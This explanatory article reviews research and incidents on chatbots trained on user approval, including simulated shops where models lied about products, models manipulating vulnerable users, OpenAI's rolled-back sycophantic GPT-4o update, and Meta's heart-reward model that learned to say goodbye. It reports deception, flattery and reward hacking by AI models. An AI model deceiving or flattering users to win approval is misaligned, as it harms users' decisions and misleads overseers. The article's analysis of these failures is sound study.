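|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate verdicts | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Reward model and PPO, immediate verdicts | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reward model and PPO, hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Only a failed purchase scores below zero, so −0.51 means at least 51% of shoppers bought something that didn't meet their requirement. With a reward model, the share was at least 71%. Training without a reward model was less harmful here, but the chatbot still lied about the products, so the verdicts were the main problem.

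Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO, on 200 real people.

| Measure | Immediate verdicts | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally happy with both chatbots until they learned the outcome. This is good evidence that immediate approval can fail to reveal deception by a model trained without a reward model. The purchases were imaginary, though, and the verdicts used in training came from a language model.

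### When the outcome is simulated or slow

A simulated outcome is only as accurate as the world model that predicts it. In the shop, the world model checks a purchase against a list of features, which is easy. Even when Llama-2-7B served as its own world model, true utility with PPO was positive, at 0.12. Predicting whether a smoker will relapse, or how a marriage will turn out, is far harder.

Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the world model give the chatbot no reason to deceive the user, because the errors don't depend on what the chatbot says. They are right about deception, but the chatbot can still exploit the errors. For example, if the world model underestimates the danger of skipping transplant medicine, a chatbot that persuades patients to skip it will get good verdicts in simulated hindsight.

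Hindsight feedback can also come too early to reflect harm. In Williams and colleagues' setting on risky actions, the simulated users did report back after acting, and the transplant patient said that skipping the medicine felt liberating. Because the conversation ended before any harm appeared, this feedback rewarded the chatbot for bad advice.

The theory behind hindsight simulation shows how long the wait may need to be. If the discount factor is γ and the judge sees N steps ahead, at most γ^(N+1) of the possible total reward remains hidden. After 50 steps, that limit is about 0.5% when γ is 0.9, but 60% when γ is 0.99, because a higher γ gives the distant future more weight. Waiting for real outcomes avoids the world model's errors but, as with Cursor's coding agent, still misses harm that takes years to appear or falls on someone else.

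### How far the evidence reaches

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their set-up are unrealistic. The booking system always fails, and risky actions turn out well at first. They wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. Their models were also small and are now old. A stronger model might be better at recognizing vulnerable users, but it may also have had better safety training, so the results don't directly indicate whether it would manipulate users more or less.

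The researchers did not train on real users because repeated rounds would be expensive and, in settings like therapy, ethically questionable. They instead cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training on human feedback can teach language models to mislead real evaluators. Paid evaluators should be harder to game than users, since the chatbot usually has no information about the person who will judge it and can't tailor its flattery to them.

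*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, Britain and India. It extends earlier tests of Google's Gemini 3 Pro and measures both how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much it changes people's beliefs and behaviour. It doesn't test whether training on users' approval causes the manipulation. The closest evidence on that question from a deployed product comes from an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew because the model had become too flattering.

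## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model had become far too eager to please. It flattered people, but according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ("Sycophancy" is the usual term for flattery and excessive agreement by AI.)

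Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. The next day it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about a day. In its first account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

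### Several reward signals at once

OpenAI builds an update like this from many small adjustments. It tests them separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates that model before release. During reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to prompts, and OpenAI rates those responses using several weighted reward signals. These measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

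The April update included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI initially assessed that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An invented example shows how this can happen. A user tells a chatbot that he is about to quit his job to sell an app that a competitor gives away for free. The chatbot can point out the problem kindly or curtly, or it can call the plan brilliant. The primary signal gives both honest replies 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. The thumbs signal is the share of users who would click thumbs up, which is 0.5 for the kind reply, 0.2 for the curt one and 0.9 for the flattering one.

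The total reward is the weighted sum of the signals. At first the primary signal has a weight of 1 and the thumbs signal has a weight of 0. One change raises the thumbs signal's weight to 0.5, and another lowers the primary signal's weight to 0.6. Suppose the reference policy gives the three replies equally often, and τ, which sets the penalty for moving away from that policy, is 0.1. The last two columns show how the best policy for each set of weights would behave.

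| Training | Kind | Curt | Flattering | Share of flattering replies | Thumbs up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 2% | 36% |
| Thumbs signal added | 1.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 23% | 55% |
| Primary signal weakened | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 8% | 39% |
| Both changes | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 50% | 67% |

After either change alone, the kind, honest reply still scores highest. The thumbs signal even helps, because users can tell kind replies from curt ones, while the primary signal scores them the same. But each change raises the thumbs weight relative to the primary weight, and together they push it above 75% of the primary weight, where the flattering reply scores higher than the kind one.

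The share of flattering replies is an earlier warning sign than the ranking. It rises from 2% to 23% when the designers add the thumbs signal, although the honest reply still ranks first. Designers who checked only the top-ranked reply would approve each change separately and be surprised by their combined effect.

### A live test of the weights

OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave its reward signals, but Meta has described an experiment that varied one such weight. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a Llama model for Meta's chatbot. All three used a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and differed only in the weight on a third signal, the predicted chance that a user would react to the response with a heart. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

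| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users give hearts to about one message in a thousand, so a 28% rise means about 1.28 hearts per thousand messages instead of 1. The margin of error for the smaller rise runs from about 1% to 19%. The helpfulness scores come from a reward model, not from users.

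The word "bye" appears in the table because people often leave a heart as they end a chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model learned to end conversations, and at the highest weight it sometimes said goodbye on every turn, even when the user was still writing. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people most like a cheerful tone and bad advice can do a lot of harm.

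Han and colleagues attribute the loss of helpfulness to a limit on how far training can move the model from its starting point. The more of that movement goes toward getting hearts, the less is left for helpfulness. Adding a new signal can therefore weaken an old one even if the old one's weight stays the same. Something similar may have happened to OpenAI's primary signal.

### How much of the flattery comes from approval

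A user's click also differs from a paid annotator's verdict because the user wrote the prompt. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that this makes flattery worse. People who judge answers to their own questions share any misconception in them, so they tend to prefer agreement to correction. An independent annotator may not share the misconception, though annotators can also favour a reply because it seems more supportive.

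According to the paper, light training pressure increases flattery when the starting model's agreeing replies to a mistaken user earn more reward on average than its correcting ones. In the invented example with both changes, this condition holds because the flattering reply earns 0.75 and the two honest ones average 0.655. With the thumbs signal alone, the flattering reply earns 0.95 and the honest ones average 0.975, so training still reduces flattery below the starting model's rate of one in three.

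To see how often real reward models meet the condition, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several ordinary replies, flattery increased on those questions and decreased on the rest.

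Shapira and colleagues also calculate the smallest penalty on agreement with false beliefs that stops training from increasing flattery. In the invented example, a penalty of about 0.07 points brings flattery down from 50% to the original 33%, which is still high. The penalty also requires a program that recognizes agreement, and a model can learn to agree in ways the program misses.

Approval is only one source of flattery, and it may not be the main one. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, after each stage of training. Three tests measured whether a model gives up a correct answer under pressure, echoes a user's opinions, or takes the user's side in personal conflicts. By the end of imitation training, every model already had at least 92% of the flattery score it would have after preference training.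 Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

That study covers training on pairs of responses, and thumbs clicks from live users could well have a stronger effect. But its result fits OpenAI's remark about a signal that had limited flattery. If a model already tends to flatter after imitation training, weakening such a signal will bring the flattery back, even if the new signal adds little flattery.

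### Why testing missed it

OpenAI tested the update in four ways. Its offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. Its safety evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users. The small number of users who tried the new model in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each model before launch, said it "felt" slightly off.

None of the launch tests measured flattery, although OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave, already discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Nobody had explicitly asked the expert testers to look for flattery, and some of them were more worried about the change in the model's tone and style.

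The A/B test had a deeper fault, because it partly relied on the same kind of user feedback as the training. OpenAI lists its measures as thumbs up and thumbs down, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns. If training teaches a model to get more thumbs up by flattering people, a test that counts thumbs up will show an improvement. In the invented example, the version that flatters half the time gets 67% thumbs up, compared with 36% for the most honest version. A larger A/B test would have had the same bias, so it would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong choice.

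Meta's model for predicting hearts had also predicted how the rate of hearts would change across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95. This is good evidence that the model predicts hearts, but it doesn't show whether hearts go to good answers. Han and colleagues recommend using the model for release decisions only together with separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

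The expert testers were the only group judging the model by a standard other than users' approval. OpenAI launched it despite their sense that something was slightly off, because the signals from users were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, considers it the biggest mistake of the affair, though that is easy to say in hindsight. Testers probably feel that something is slightly off about many models, and a company that stopped for every such remark would release very little. A test for flattery would have let OpenAI check whether the testers were right.

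### What OpenAI did not disclose

OpenAI never said how much each change contributed. It wrote only that the thumbs signal had "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory made flattery worse in some cases. It published no figures for flattery before and after the update, and didn't explain what the primary signal was. The system prompt may also have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a post in which Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

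It is unclear how new the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks was. According to the first account, OpenAI already used them to teach its models, but the later account describes them as an addition.

OpenAI also didn't say whether it used the clicks to train a reward model or trained GPT-4o on them directly. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article about the incident, says that the new signal weakened "other reward models", but OpenAI referred only to signals. A reward model is a reasonable guess, because the model writes new responses during training and no user has clicked on those. But OpenAI could also have trained on the stored clicks directly, with a method like KTO.

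The incident is therefore evidence about the feedback and the weight it was given. It doesn't show whether learning directly from verdicts is better than learning from a model of them. It is consistent with the experiments on simulated users, where chatbots trained without a separate reward model also learned to flatter.

### Promises and later measurements

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including those of deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test looks good. It also said it would add tests for flattery to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and consider an early trial phase for volunteers.

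These promises address the faults in the testing fairly well. Another promise, to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, is more doubtful. In an experiment with 2,405 people, published in *Science* in March 2026, those who had talked to a flattering AI became surer that they were right and less willing to apologize. They also trusted the AI more and were keener to use it again (Lee, 2026, *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*). If flattery brings people back, a measure based on how many users return will reward it too. Long-term feedback helps only if people eventually notice the harm and blame the chatbot for it.

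OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, flattered users less. In the company's own tests, the rate of flattery fell from 14.5% for GPT-4o to below 6%, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект починає сперечатися з людьми* (2026). Among ChatGPT users, it fell by 69% on the free version and 75% for subscribers. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) also found less flattery and more disagreement in GPT-5, but still counted nearly one instance of flattery per turn in its test conversations. That rate isn't comparable with the one from OpenAI's tests, since each depends on what the testers count as flattery and which conversations they choose.

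Results also vary with how and when a model is tested. In the same study, the August version of GPT-5, accessed through the API, showed about ten times as many bad behaviours as good ones. For the October version, the ratio was roughly the reverse. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found that flattery differs between the chat apps and APIs of four newer models, including ChatGPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A company that tests only through the API may therefore misjudge what its users see.

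By September 2026 OpenAI had an alignment evaluation that could block a model even from internal use. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) presents it mainly as protection against a model with dangerous hacking skills, so it is a broader safeguard than the one promised after the GPT-4o update. The card also reports that Astra did better than its predecessor on a test of whether the model encourages emotional reliance in teenagers.

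Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measures flattery in real use in more detail. Its researchers used an automatic classifier on about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what to do in their personal lives. Claude flattered the user in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Flattery was twice as common when the user pushed back, at 18% compared with 9%.

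Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship problems. Claude wrote two responses to each problem, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles. To test the new models, the researchers searched real conversations, which users had shared with Anthropic by clicking thumbs up or down, for cases where older models had flattered someone. They gave the new models the first part of each conversation, as if the new models had written the flattery themselves, and checked whether they would stop flattering the person.

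In this test, Claude Opus 4.7 flattered users about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it also improved on other subjects. Anthropic says it can't attribute the gain to the new training data because so much else changed between the two models.

Using clicks to find difficult test cases is probably safer than using them as a reward, because a user's approval of a flattering answer then counts against the model that gave it. But Claude models did the grading in both the training and the test, so flattery that Claude doesn't recognize could pass both unless the researchers caught it in the small subset of test grades they checked by hand.
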